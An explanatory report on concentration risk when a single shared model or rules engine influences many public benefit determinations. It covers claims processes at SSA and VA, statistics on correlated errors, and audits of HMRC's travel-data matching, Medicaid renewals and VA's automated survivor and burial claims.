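# Concentration risk when one AI model shapes every decision in a public benefits claims process

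## Where can one model enter a claims process?

Benefit schemes pay money to people who meet conditions the law sets, such as having a disability, a lost job or a low income. In the claims process, a person applies, the agency gathers evidence and makes an official decision on the claim (a determination), and the person receives a notice and may appeal. The process also includes the agency's own quality checks. When many officials make determinations, their mistakes differ from one official to another. Agencies increasingly pass their whole caseload (all the claims a scheme handles in a period) through a shared model, which is a single model, rules engine or vendor system whose output affects many determinations. A mistake in a shared model is a shared error, which has one cause and recurs in every claim that meets the same condition.

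The resulting danger is called concentration risk, a term from banking. A bank that lends to a thousand unrelated borrowers expects a few to default each year, and its losses stay fairly steady because the defaults are largely independent. A bank that lends the same sum to a thousand households in one mining town can look just as healthy for years, until the mine closes and the loans fail together. The average loss per loan might be equal at the two banks, but the second is much more likely to suffer a loss it cannot absorb. In a benefit scheme, concentration risk is the chance of very large total harm because many determinations depend on one component. The analogy is imperfect because a bank chooses its loans and holds capital against them, while claimants do not choose the model and mostly have no reserves.

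Such tools are already common in government, though the figures are rough. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) says in *Super intelligence at Social Security* that it has used them for more than 20 years. Its *Request for Information (RFI)* (August 2026) asked outsiders how to extend AI, including "agentic" AI that carries out multi-step tasks, across programmes that serve 70 million people. *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026), testimony by the chief scientist of Congress's audit office, says the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) reported 40 uses of AI in 2023, 229 in 2024 and 367 in December 2025. *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (Global Government Forum, 2026) gives a total of 3,611 uses, about half of them deployed or in pilots; most have nothing to do with benefits. In Europe, *Effective use of AI in Social Security* (OECD) describes eligibility checks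 and document processing in Catalonia, Germany and Finland. These counts leave out how many determinations pass through each tool, which matters most for concentration risk.

### Kinds of system and the roles they play

The word "model" covers three rather different things here:

- A fixed-rule system applies conditions that people wrote down, for example "if monthly earnings exceed the limit, stop". The same input always gives the same answer. If someone enters the wrong limit, every claim in the affected range comes out wrong.
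- A statistical score is a number that software computes from patterns in past claims, such as the probability that an examiner would allow this one. Its errors tend to gather among people whom the past data represent badly, and there may be no single faulty line to correct.
- A language model reads and writes text, having learned from vast amounts of it. Kawamoto (2026), in *Technical Capabilities and Considerations for the Use of AI*, told a workshop on Social Security disability that recent models had significantly reduced the invented facts that troubled earlier ones in healthcare. Output can still vary between runs and with the wording of the instructions. A shared error may therefore show up as a raised failure rate in files of a certain type, without touching every one of them.

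Any of these can fill either of two roles. In end-to-end automation, software decides the claim and issues the notice with no human involved. In decision support, software prepares evidence or advice and an official makes the determination. The role matters as much as the technology, because a simple rule that automatically refuses people can do more damage than a sophisticated language model that only sorts their paperwork.

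### One claim, from intake to appeal

Ruth, an invented claimant, is a 54-year-old former warehouse packer with a damaged spine and depression. She applies for Social Security Disability Insurance, which covers people with a sufficient work record. According to SSA's slides for the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Medical Record in the Context of Social Security* (2026), a federal field office takes the application and checks the non-medical requirements, a state office gathers medical evidence and makes the first decision, and a federal administrative law judge hears appeals.

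Fixed rules can handle much of the work at intake. In 2026, earnings of $1,690 a month or more generally count as "substantial gainful activity", which rules out disability benefit, and comparing two numbers needs no judgement. Intake also uses a statistical score. The Social Security Administration (2024) says its Quick Disability Determinations model screens new applications for cases where approval is highly likely and medical evidence is readily available, and staff take those first. Ruth, with two conditions and scattered records, would probably not be selected. A low score doesn't deny anyone benefits, but it does delay the decision. IBTimes UK's *Social Security Disability Backlog Grew by 58,000* (2026) reports that 911,000 claims were awaiting a first decision on 30 September 2026 and that the average wait was 185 days. The delay may also affect some groups more than others. The National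 Academy of Social Insurance's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technology, and Disability Benefits* (2025) reports that an outside evaluation found the fast-tracked cases were mostly cancer and that Black and Hispanic claimants, among others, were underrepresented. The evaluators did not settle whether the model was biased.

Next the state office asks Ruth's doctors for her records, which can arrive by post, fax, upload portal or electronic exchange. In *Social Security expands electronic health record sharing to speed up disability claims* (Robles, 2026), an official says the exchange gives access to complete records "within seconds or minutes". The exchange doesn't assess Ruth's claim, but if it failed to carry physiotherapists' notes, every claimant who relied on them would have a thinner file, and an examiner might have no way to see the gap.

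A shared model may also have shaped the medical evidence before SSA asked for it. At the same workshop as Kawamoto, Vincent Liu of the Permanente Medical Group reported that about two thirds of hospitals with the Epic record system use ambient scribes, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. Liu said clinicians still review every draft. But SSA does not choose the scribe, and its examiners read the finished notes as medical evidence.

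A model can also enter when an examiner reviews the claimant's records, which can exceed 1,000 pages and are around 80% unstructured, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance. Some state examiners use a tool called IMAGEN, which combines language processing with predictive analytics to organise the records and highlight key evidence. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* describes federal support for enhancing it. The main risk at this step is omission, because an examiner can see and check an invented diagnosis, but nothing in the summary shows that a real one is missing. If a tool highlights only evidence in favour of an allowance, an examiner may also treat a lack of highlights as a reason to refuse. The National Academy of Social Insurance says nobody knows how many denials result from a lack of positive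 evidence.

A readiness check before the decision determines whether the file is complete enough to decide on. Fixed rules can compare the file with a checklist, and a language model can look for missing results from tests a doctor ordered. VA's Automated Decision Support tools are used at this stage. A file wrongly marked ready reaches the examiner with too little evidence, while a file wrongly marked not ready sends Ruth to an examination she did not need and lengthens her wait.

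The decision depends on five questions. Is Ruth working above the earnings limit? Is her impairment severe, and will it last at least 12 months? Does it match or equal an entry on SSA's list of conditions that clearly qualify? If not, can she still do her old job? If she can't, could she adjust to other work, given her age, education and experience? The effect of a software error would depend heavily on which question it affected. SSA never refuses a claim merely for failing to match the list, so if a tool missed a match, Ruth would move on to the fourth question and could still be approved. The last two questions depend on the most she can still do at work despite her limitations, and a system that consistently overestimated that capacity would turn approvals into refusals. SSA leaves this judgement to people. However, Thomas told Congress that VA expects generative AI (software that produces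 new text or other content) to become capable of "preliminary adjudication" of veterans' claims.

Ruth then gets her notice. A single flawed template can spoil thousands of these letters. Thomas reports that VA's inspector general reviewed claims for service-connected deaths and found legal or procedural problems in almost all of the automated decisions and letters. Thomas treats this as a case of automation and discusses AI separately. El Cronista reports that in October 2026 SSA began replacing several hearing documents with one short Decision Notice, at first only for a limited number of fully favourable decisions. A flaw in the new wording would therefore initially reach few people, all of whom had won their cases.

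SSA checks quality by reviewing a share of the state offices' determinations. Its reviewers work from the file that the state office assembled, so they will probably miss anything the exchange or the state office left out. At the hearing stage, a separate tool called Insight checks judges' draft decisions for weaknesses and inconsistencies. Software can also choose which claims people should check, as some state food-assistance tools and a British model do.

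If the examiner refuses Ruth, she can ask the state office to reconsider and then request a hearing. The reconsideration may be less independent than it sounds, because examiners use IMAGEN for that too. The National Academy of Social Insurance estimates that 48% of the initial denials that people appeal end in an allowance, but other people with good claims drop out. An error that discourages or confuses people can therefore remove the cases that would have exposed it.

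### How dependence builds up

The most familiar form of dependence is using one model for all claimants. If every examiner used the same summary tool and it mishandled spinal scans, the summaries for Ruth and everyone else with a similar scan would have the same omission. The fault would affect each person once, and the total harm would grow with the number of people affected.

Using one model at several steps of the same claim creates a different problem. A language model might summarise Ruth's file, declare it ready, draft the refusal and then review the draft. If it misread the scan at the first step, it may well misread it again at the fourth, so the review adds little even though her claim has formally passed four stages. This would be a problem for Ruth even if she were the only claimant in the country. SSA's present arrangement is better because Insight and IMAGEN are separate applications,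 although both rely on evidence gathered by the same process.

Finally, one vendor can serve several schemes or states. People with disabilities are more likely than others to need food assistance or Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, as well as disability benefit. If one vendor's product misreads Ruth's income in all of these, she could lose her main support and her fallback in the same month. Outsiders may struggle to see that the errors are connected. The National Academy of Social Insurance warns that contractors' claims to trade secrets can keep people from learning how a system reached its result, and this applies to simple rule-based automation as much as to AI.

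### What can go wrong, and for whom

A wrongful denial refuses benefits to someone who is entitled to them, and the claimant bears all of the harm immediately. Ruth goes without income while she appeals, or permanently if she does not.

When an agency wrongly grants a claim, public funds bear the loss first, but the recipient often ends up owing the money back, sometimes long after spending it on rent. Recovery does not reliably make up the public loss either. The Empire Justice Center's *OIG Report* summarises a May 2026 audit by SSA's inspector general, who found that SSA often spends more on pursuing small overpayments than it gets back. An agency therefore cannot make a shared model safe simply by tilting it towards approval, though a mistaken payment usually leaves more time for repair than a mistaken refusal.

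A procedural defect is a failure in how the agency decided or gave notice, even if the result is correct. For example, the letter may omit the reason, the evidence considered or the deadline for appeal. Ruth bears this one too, because she cannot contest a decision she doesn't understand. The agency bears it later if it has to reissue the letters or reopen the cases. The three kinds of failure can overlap. The worst combination for Ruth is a wrongful denial with a defective notice, because the notice hides the error in the denial.

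### Does every use deserve the same alarm?

In *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (2024), Martin, Surani and colleagues at Stanford rank uses of AI in unemployment insurance by their probable influence on the outcome of a claim. Basic process automation and text recognition are at the low end. Document summaries, error checks on draft decisions, the grouping of similar cases and chatbots are in the middle. Fraud flags, preliminary decisions and fully automatic adjudication are at the high end. They make a strong case that risk may vary more within benefits adjudication than between it and other fields, and that a rule imposing the same safeguards on every use would therefore block harmless tools along with dangerous ones.

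They also compare software with how agencies actually perform, rather than with an ideal official. They note that in 2022, nearly half of the denials in the main US food-assistance programme were either wrongly decided by people or issued without proper notice. Before the pandemic, agencies paid 97% of unemployment claims on time; when applications surged, the rate fell below 60%. Delays and human errors also harm claimants, and a rule that keeps useful tools out prolongs those harms.

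The ranking is still incomplete for concentration risk because it orders tools by their influence on a single claim. Total harm also depends on exposure, the number of determinations a shared error can reach before someone stops it. SSA processed 2.3 million disability claims in fiscal 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says*. If text recognition misread a handwritten 1 as a 7 in dates of injury, and this changed the result in one claim out of 500, there would be 4,600 wrong results in a year at that volume. A preliminary-decision tool that went wrong in one claim out of ten, in a pilot of 2,000, would produce 200. Martin and colleagues recommend that agencies regularly have people examine random samples of AI output, which could catch either kind of error. But they consider these checks especially important for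 tools with more influence on the determination, and by that standard text recognition would be a low priority.

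## How do errors add up when they share a cause?

The 4,600 wrong results from misread dates are an average over many possible years, which doesn't show how far a single year could stray from it. As with the bank that lends to one mining town, a shared cause can keep the total low in most years and make it enormous in one. Anyone judging a shared model therefore also needs the error correlation, which is how much more likely one determination is to be wrong when another is wrong.

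### Where shared errors come from

The same mistake can recur across a caseload for at least four reasons: a faulty data feed, a misread rule, a type of case the model handles badly, and a weakness that dishonest applicants can exploit repeatedly.

A recent example of a faulty feed comes from the United Kingdom, where HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC) pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC tried to find claimants who had moved abroad without telling it. The Home Office compared benefit records with airline passenger data and returned the names of those who seemed to have been away for more than 12 weeks. But the data recorded intended journeys, so a claimant who fell ill and cancelled a flight could appear to have emigrated. The data also covered only flights, so a family that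 flew out and came home by ferry or train might never appear to return. Between August and October 2025, HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. By April 2026 it had confirmed that 59% of them, about 14,000 people, were eligible.

The feed doesn't account for all 14,000. Any tool that picks claims for checking will catch some people who qualify, and in HMRC's pilot the comparable share was 46%. HMRC also let people confirm their eligibility by phone, which probably lowered the standard of proof. But after the pilot, HMRC dropped an early check of payroll records because the project's temporary staff lacked the experience to do it, and it then relied more on the travel data. The matching followed a fixed rule. HMRC told the auditors that staff decided on each suspension, but the errors still weren't independent because the staff all started from the same flawed list.

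A wrong rule can cause errors even when the records are accurate. In the United States, states must renew a person's Medicaid automatically if their data show that the person still qualifies. *CMS Reveals States Are Incorrectly Processing Ex Parte Renewals* (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, 2023) explains that the regulation covers individuals and gives no basis for renewing whole households at once. Many states' systems processed renewals by household anyway. According to HFMA's *CMS pressures states to restore Medicaid coverage for some beneficiaries*, 29 states and Washington, D.C., acknowledged the problem. CMS (2023), the federal agency in charge, announced that nearly 500,000 people would get their coverage back. The systems were rule-based automation and worked as programmed. A wrong rule causes errors in every claim it covers, so a failure rate near 100% makes a shared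 cause likely. VA's inspector general found such a rate in automated decisions on service-connected deaths.

Gaps in a model's training data can cause shared errors even when the code has no fault. A language model might summarise ordinary back injuries well but make mistakes on a rare metabolic disease because its training data contained few such records. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026), which concerns groups of AI agents built on one underlying model, warns that an unusual case can trigger the same failure in all of them at once. Adding more agents doesn't help, because each has the same flaw. Among a few hundred human examiners, somebody has probably seen the disease before, but a shared summary tool gives them all much the same summary. Even a 30% failure rate on claims involving the disease would produce a cluster of errors.

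Applicants can also search for a flaw to exploit. A false statement that fools one official may fail with the next, but one that gets past a shared model will probably do so again, and whoever discovers it can repeat it or pass it on. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) analyse the incentive to look for such flaws in AI systems at financial firms. If an attacker gains more when more systems share a weakness, but the attack takes no more effort, widely shared systems become better targets. In a benefit scheme, most of the resulting errors would be wrongful grants, and their past frequency would be a poor guide to the future because the rate could jump as soon as somebody found the flaw.

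### The variance of the error count

Take n claims, each with probability p of a wrong determination. The expected number of errors is np, whether or not the errors share a cause. The variance is the average squared distance between the actual number and that expectation. Its square root, the standard deviation, expresses the same scatter in claims. If every pair of claims has the same error correlation r, then:

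variance = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

The part before the square bracket is the variance for independent errors. Each claim counts as 1 if the determination is wrong and 0 if it is right. The variance of that single count is p(1 − p), so n unrelated claims have n times as much. The bracket accounts for shared causes, because each claim pairs with n − 1 others and each of those pairings adds r times p(1 − p). The bracket ranges from 1 when r is zero, which leaves the variance unchanged, to n when r is 1 and all the determinations are right or wrong together.

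The formula follows from two equations in *Model Risk in Credit Risk* (Fontana, Luciano and Semeraro, 2019) for loans that either default or don't. One gives the probability that two given loans both default as p² + rp(1 − p). Dividing by p makes r easier to interpret for benefit claims. If one determination is wrong, the chance that another is wrong rises from p to p + r(1 − p).

Very small correlations matter when n is large. With 100,000 claims, a 5% error rate and a correlation of 0.001, finding one wrong determination raises the chance that another is wrong from 5% to 5.095%, a difference nobody would notice by comparing pairs of files. Yet the bracketed term is about 101, so the standard deviation is 693, about ten times the 69 it would be with independent errors.

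The effective number of independent decisions is n/[1 + (n − 1)r], where r is the correlation between errors. It is the number of unrelated determinations that would produce an error rate as variable as the real one. Survey statisticians devised the correction for samples in which people resemble their neighbours. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies it to language models that classify the same texts, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) uses the same method to count ten models with an average error correlation of 0.206 as 3.51 independent ones. However large the caseload, the effective number can never exceed 1/r. At a correlation of 0.001, 100,000 claims count as about 990, and ten million would count as just under 1,000.

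Nagaraj and Lee show the same ceiling in a simulation with illustrative figures. A single AI agent needed a reserve of $2,245 to cover its losses at the 99% level. With 256 independent agents, each needed only $153 because good and bad results partly cancelled out. When the 256 agents shared one base model, each needed $782. Pooling then reduced the reserve only up to a point, because the agents tended to fail together.

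### Two schemes with the same average

Suppose a scheme handles 100,000 claims a year with an expected error rate of 5%, or 5,000 errors. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is about 69, so the total would be between 4,800 and 5,200 in nearly every year.

Now suppose the scheme relies on a shared model, with a 95% chance that the model errs on 2% of claims and a 5% chance that it errs on 62%. The expected error rate is still 5% (0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 62%), but the scheme will now make either about 2,000 errors or about 62,000. The standard deviation of the error count is roughly 13,100, or 190 times as large as before.

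The correlation in this example is 0.36, which is the variance of the error rate (0.0171) divided by p(1 − p) (0.0475). One wrong determination raises the chance that the next is wrong from 5% to 39%, because it suggests that the bad state has arrived. The effective number of independent decisions among the 100,000 is 2.8.

The 5% chance describes what the agency doesn't know, such as whether the data feed is sound or broken this year. Within either state, the errors in this example are independent, so all the correlation comes from the shared uncertainty about which state the scheme is in. Hatmi (2026) describes the same pattern in *The Flattening*, an essay about companies that use AI to standardise the inputs to their decisions. Losses split into two clusters, and the mean falls between them, where almost no actual result lies. In the benefit scheme, a planner would budget for 5,000 errors,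 but a year with that number would practically never happen.

A more accurate model doesn't necessarily make the scheme safer. If an upgrade halved the ordinary error rate to 1% but left the rate in the bad state at 62%, average accuracy would improve from 95% to almost 96%, but r would rise to 0.45 and the standard deviation would grow slightly, to about 13,300. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a paper on language-model agents in financial markets, similarly argues that evaluators usually ask whether a single deployment beats a baseline, but that correlated risk persists as the number of agents grows.

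Tests that look at one claim at a time can't detect correlation between errors. Nagaraj and Lee raised the correlation in their simulation from 0.55 to 0.80 (they define it a little differently from r), and the increase breached none of the limits they had set for a single customer session. Correlation changes how failures cluster, but not the odds of failure in any one session.

### When the average is enough, and when it isn't

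There is a reasonable case for ignoring whether errors share a cause if harm is proportional, meaning each error does the same damage however many others there are, and reversible, meaning the agency can fully repair it. In 20 typical years, the two-state scheme would produce 2,000 errors in each of 19 years and 62,000 in the other, for a total of 100,000. Twenty years at 5,000 errors a year would produce the same total. A claimant like Ruth faces a 5% chance of error under either arrangement. An agency with unlimited capacity to correct mistakes could reasonably choose between the two on average accuracy and cost.

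Agencies can hear only a limited number of appeals each year. Suppose the limit is 10,000 and the errors are wrongful denials. The independent scheme's 5,000 errors would take six months to clear, and 2,000 would take about ten weeks. The 62,000 would take over six years, even if no new errors arrived and nobody who was correctly refused appealed. If each later year added another 2,000 errors, clearing the backlog would take nearly eight years.

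Total waiting also grows faster than the number of errors. If N people join an empty queue together, the last of them waits N/10,000 years and the average person waits about half as long, so total waiting is N²/20,000 person-years. The independent scheme produces 1,250 person-years of waiting. The two-state scheme produces 200 in a good year and 192,200 in a bad one, or 9,800 on average, which is nearly eight times as much for the same expected number of errors. The difference arises because expected waiting depends on the average of N², which equals the square of the mean plus the variance.

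Long waits can make reversible harm permanent. A back payment in the fourth year will not return a flat that the claimant lost in the second. Nagaraj and Lee separate expected harm, which an institution can budget for, from unexpected harm, which is the gap between the average and a very bad outcome and requires some kind of reserve. Insurers think similarly, and *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) treats simultaneous errors by several models as an aggregated risk. Nagaraj and Lee argue that no reserve is adequate for irreversible harm and that only prevention works. But their proof assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible act. That assumption fits a bank transfer better than a benefit refusal, where there is often some time to step in before the rent is due.

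Each error may also do more damage in years when there are more errors. Nagaraj and Lee simulate attacks that simultaneously raise the chance of a harmful action, reduce the chance of recovery and widen the action's reach. Multiplying the three averages gives an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true figure in the simulation is $1,775. A benefit scheme could face something similar if a data feed broke during a recession, when appeals were already slow and claimants had less to fall back on.

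A shared cause can also make errors much faster to repair than you would expect from the length of the queue. After the complaints began, HMRC ran a simplified payroll check on its open enquiries and automatically reinstated 5,327 payments by mid-November. By the end of December it had finished with 93% of the claimants it found eligible. The six-year estimate therefore applies to errors that need individual review, or whose common cause nobody has identified. Even the quick repair took a lot of work. HMRC stopped opening new enquiries at the end of October so that staff could deal with existing ones, and it handled more than 22,500 calls.

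Some harm extends beyond individual claimants. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) contrasts harms that add up with collective harms, in which a social or institutional function breaks down. The harm in HMRC's case was mostly additive, but the National Audit Office also found damage to public trust, which repaying 14,000 people does not automatically restore.

### Why one group usually bears the error

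People who trigger the same error tend to have other things in common. Under HMRC's matching, someone who flew out of Northern Ireland but came home through the Republic of Ireland and across the land border could look like an emigrant. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* reports that families in the north often use Dublin's airport, the island's busiest, for cheaper flights. One Belfast mother lost her payments after a short trip to Italy.

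About 800 of the 23,794 claimants lived in Northern Ireland. If the matching had been wrong about all 800 and right about everyone else, it would still have been 97% accurate. The problem also looks very small against the whole caseload, since 14,000 wrongful suspensions among 6.9 million families is 0.2%. Before the rollout, HMRC estimated that the scheme would affect less than 1% of recipients and that eligible people would face only a small administrative burden. The percentage was right, but the burden for anyone whose flight had been to a country in the European Economic Area included a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

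In Medicaid, children were most at risk. They are more likely than others in their household to remain eligible, so a system that renews by household can remove people who still qualify. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families cites a federal projection that 74% of the children who lost coverage would still be eligible, and considers administrative failures like this one a key reason for those losses.

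If a model gets every claim wrong in a group of 3,000 and errs on 2% of the other 97,000, it makes 4,940 errors in 100,000 claims. An agency that tolerates a 5% error rate would accept that model. Reporting accuracy separately for each group would expose the problem, but only if someone had thought of the right group in advance. The usual breakdowns by age, sex or ethnicity would not single out people who fly from Belfast and return through Dublin. The agency may not even be able to retrieve the information it needs. HMRC, for example, could not tell the auditors how many of its enquiries concerned travellers to the European Economic Area.

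### What a single correlation figure leaves out

Two schemes can have the same error rate and correlation but very different worst cases. Each row below describes a scheme with 100,000 claims, an expected error rate of 5% and a correlation of 0.36.

| Errors in an ordinary year | Errors in a bad year | Chance of a bad year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39,200 | 12.8% |
| 2,000 | 62,000 | 5% |
| 3,200 | 100,000 | 1.9% |

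All three schemes have the same standard deviation and the same expected waiting time in the appeals queue, which depends only on the mean and the variance. But clearing the queue after a bad year would take about four years in the first scheme, six in the second and ten in the third. An agency needs only r to work out the expected wait, but it needs the whole distribution to work out how bad the delays could get.

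Fontana and colleagues took 100 loans, each with a 1.7% chance of default and a correlation of one sixth between any two, and calculated the number of defaults a lender could be 99% sure of not exceeding. The result ranged from 2 to 55, depending on the form of the dependence between loans, and a standard model gave 29. Without any information on the correlation, the range was 1 to 100, so knowing the correlation narrows the range, but not by enough to plan on. Other credit researchers have tried to loosen the assumptions. *Robust Bernoulli mixture models for credit portfolio risk* (Ansari and Lütkebohmert, 2024) goes beyond the usual Gaussian copula, which links borrowers through a bell curve and can understate how often they fail together in extreme conditions.

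The formula also treats every pair of claims alike. Suppose that 3,000 claims out of 100,000 depend on one rule, with a 5% chance that the rule is wrong and makes all of them wrong, while each remaining claim has its own independent 5% chance of error. The average correlation over all pairs is then 0.0009. A slight dependence among all 100,000 claims could produce the same average, so the figure doesn't show that 3,000 claims will either all be right or all be wrong. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found a milder version of this problem in its ten language models. An alternative count based on the full pattern of correlations came to 6.74, compared with 3.51 for the count based on their average, which suggests that more than one common factor affected the models.

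Finally, r is hard to estimate because the bad years that reveal it are rare. Fontana and colleagues say that scarce data on joint defaults is a main difficulty in their field. If each year's state in the two-state scheme doesn't depend on earlier years, an agency with ten years of records has a 60% chance of never having seen a bad year. Its records would then show an error rate of 2% and a correlation near zero, and the shared model would look better than the independent scheme in every respect.

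## Does a human decision at the end keep errors apart?

An agency with only a few years of records may not know how strongly its errors are correlated, but it can still put a person between the shared model and the claimant. If hundreds of officials each review their own files before deciding, a software mistake should harm only the claimants whose official overlooks it. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) is a good place to examine this idea because its software decides some claims from bereaved families with no human involved, while in disability claims it prepares the file and an employee decides. VA has described both systems as running mainly on fixed rules.

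### Survivors' claims with no human involved

VA pays a monthly, tax-free benefit called Dependency and Indemnity Compensation to survivors of veterans whose deaths resulted from their military service. The Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA), the part of VA that handles claims, began phasing in automation for these claims around 2020. The software extracts data from documents such as the application and the death certificate, then applies rules that VBA staff wrote. If the claim meets every rule, the software can produce the decision, authorise the payment and issue the letter. If the claim fails any rule, it goes to an employee, so only an employee can refuse the benefit.

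*Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026), an audit by the VA Office of Inspector General, covers about 8,100 claims that the software granted between September 2023 and August 2024. The auditors sampled 80 cases in which high blood pressure had caused or contributed to the death, because early tests had suggested these contained more mistakes, and 80 cases with other causes. They weighted the results to represent all the automated grants.

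In all 160 cases, the decision failed to list the evidence properly. Most decisions named only the death certificate and left out, for instance, the evidence that the claimant was the surviving spouse. In 145 cases the letter also omitted the favourable findings, which are facts VA has accepted in the claimant's favour and which bind later decision-makers unless there is a clear and unmistakable error. The letters' "Findings of Facts" section typically just referred the family to a generic attachment about the legal criteria. Allowing for sampling error, VA OIG estimates that at least 8,000 of the 8,100 decisions or letters had a legal or procedural defect.

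The auditors found that the available evidence supported granting most of these families' claims, although the headline of WHQR's *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* (2026) suggests otherwise. Some defects hardly affected families, such as internal code sheets that listed disabilities in the wrong order. But the missing findings could matter a great deal if VA later tried to withdraw the benefit and the family had no clear record of what VA had accepted.

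Payment errors were much rarer, with nine in the sample of 160. The auditors' central estimates were 418 decisions with payment errors, or about 5%, and $6.7 million in improper payments. Nine cases are too few to give a precise figure, so the auditors reported the lower limits of about 190 decisions, or 2%, and at least $2.7 million. Both dollar amounts include underpayments.

*A VA system paid out millions in 'improper' claims* (Nieberg, 2026) describes a case in which the software approved payments of $22,692 in two days. The veteran's service-connected condition was hypertension, but the death certificate gave pulmonary hypertension, a different disease, and VA had no medical opinion connecting the two. An experienced official might well have questioned the word "pulmonary", but the software approved the claim and would presumably have treated the next such certificate the same way.

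VBA's quality checks were unlikely to find the defects in the letters. For manual claims, reviewers use a checklist that covers the summary of evidence, how staff developed the claim and the decision. The checklist for automated claims focuses on whether the software extracted the data correctly, followed its programmed requirements and was right to grant the benefit. It does not cover everything the law requires in the letter. A letter could therefore pass if the software worked as designed, even if the designers had left out something the law requires.

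A VBA analyst had warned in April 2020 that automated decisions listed only the death certificate. The office in charge closed the report the same month, concluding that listing the certificate was enough because the letter would mention the application. When the auditors looked at 20 more decisions from September and October 2025, they found similar errors.

VBA defended the separate checklists by saying that the manual ones check for human variance, which doesn't exist when software follows fixed requirements. This is a good reason to check fewer automated letters, since an omission caused by a rule will recur wherever the rule applies, but not to check less of each letter, because somebody still has to compare at least one of them with the law. VBA agreed to revise the automated checklist but insisted that it need not be identical to the manual version.

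VBA also maintained that the automated decisions met all legal requirements. It said the rules set no minimum number of favourable findings and allow VA to put them in either the decision or the letter. It also questioned how the auditors had treated hypertension cases. VA OIG replied that it had sampled those cases more heavily to test an early suspicion and had never concluded that they were more prone to error. It added that VBA's quality staff had agreed on the errors it identified. VBA set October 2026 as its target for improving the letters and decisions.

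The audit cannshow that automation made the letters worse, because it had no matching sample of manual ones. Staff also make errors. VA OIG's *Review of VBA’s Processing of Adverse Actions for Service-Connected Disability Compensation* (2026) found that they did not always follow the law on due process when reducing or stopping benefits. The death claims stand out for their uniformity. A sample of 160 human decisions would probably have contained a mixture of good and bad evidence lists.

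Congress had already required VA, in a 2022 law on veterans' exposure to toxic substances called the PACT Act, to describe how its modernisation plan would incorporate several principles. These included that automation "should not be end-to-end" and that claims processors should continue to make the decisions to approve claims. VA's plan did not disclose that software was granting some survivors' claims with no human involvement.

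VA's lawyers had advised a week before the law was enacted that the word "should" made these principles aspirational and that VA could still pay certain survivor benefits automatically. VA consulted them again after the audit and said it was considering its next steps. FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* reports that a VA official told a House subcommittee in July 2026 that a trained employee decides every disability claim. That can be true even if VA grants survivor benefits automatically, because they are a separate benefit, but a listener could easily miss the distinction.

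### A change in the law that the rules missed

VA also automates claims for burial costs, and there a shared error did leave families short of money. VA pays separate allowances for the burial, the plot and the transport of the veteran's remains. The software cannot interpret an itemised funeral bill, so it is supposed to pass any claim for transport costs to an employee, even if it has already paid the other allowances.

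VA OIG's *Delays in Pension Automation Updates* (2025) examined 150 automated burial claims from January 2023 to March 2024. It estimates that 10,300 of 12,500 claims, or 83%, contained an error, and that about 2,000 claims led to underpayments totalling $1.9 million. The sample included only eligible claimants whose files contained a funeral bill, so the error rate for all burial claims could differ considerably. The software handled 90% of burial allowances and 95% of plot allowances correctly. Most errors involved transport, which was handled incorrectly in 79% of claims.

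The main cause was a law that widened eligibility for transport payments. Congress gave VA two years' notice, and VBA staff requested a software update in August 2022, five months before the change took effect. But neither they nor VA's lawyers had noticed how far the new eligibility extended. The lawyers pointed it out in March 2023, and VBA updated the rules that August. Until then, the software had no instruction to send the affected claims to staff, and it refused the transport costs automatically.

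One surviving spouse applied in June 2023 with an itemised bill. The software paid for the burial and the plot but refused the transport costs, and staff reimbursed the remaining $655 in September. VA OIG estimates that VBA had corrected about 4,000 premature refusals of this kind before the auditors reviewed the claims. In about 1,300 other cases, nobody had paid the transport costs.

A person was supposed to decide these transport claims, but the software controlled which ones that person saw. Skilled employees in the Philadelphia office could not correct a wrong refusal that never reached them. When an agency promises that a person will decide difficult cases, the safeguard therefore depends on the rule for identifying them, and a flaw in that rule can cause the same error across many claims.

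About 900 claims show more directly how people might have kept errors apart. In these, the family had ticked "no" when asked whether they were responsible for transport costs, but had enclosed a bill showing that they were. One part of VA's manual allowed payment and another told staff to refuse it. Employees in Philadelphia gave the auditors conflicting answers about what they would do. If people had decided these claims, some families would probably have received the money and others would not. The software always gave the form precedence over the bill, so a single choice between two instructions decided about $476,000 in payments.

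Having a person decide every claim would probably have slowed processing. VA reported that average processing time for these death benefits fell from 75 days in 2019 to 38 in June 2023, although the auditors did not verify the figures. Having people available also didn't guarantee that faults were fixed quickly. In an estimated 4,700 claims, the letter did not give a decision on transport. VBA had identified that fault in August 2022, but it was still uncorrected in December 2024.

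### How Automated Decision Support prepares a file

In disability claims, employees called raters decide whether a condition is connected to military service and how severe it is. Since December 2021, VA has used a tool called Automated Decision Support to do much of the work that comes before that decision. In guides for veterans' representatives, VBA (2022) described it as extracting key terms and applying a rules engine. The process goes roughly as follows:

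1. A veteran claims for a condition that the tool covers, and the tool collects medical and service records.
2. It searches them for symptoms, medications, treatments and test results that VA has listed as relevant to that condition.
3. It puts what it finds into a summary for the rater, with links to the underlying records.
4. A rules engine uses the extracted data to judge whether there is enough medical evidence for a decision.
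5. If there is enough, the tool marks the claim as ready and sends it to a rater. If not, it orders a medical examination or drafts a request for an employee to review.

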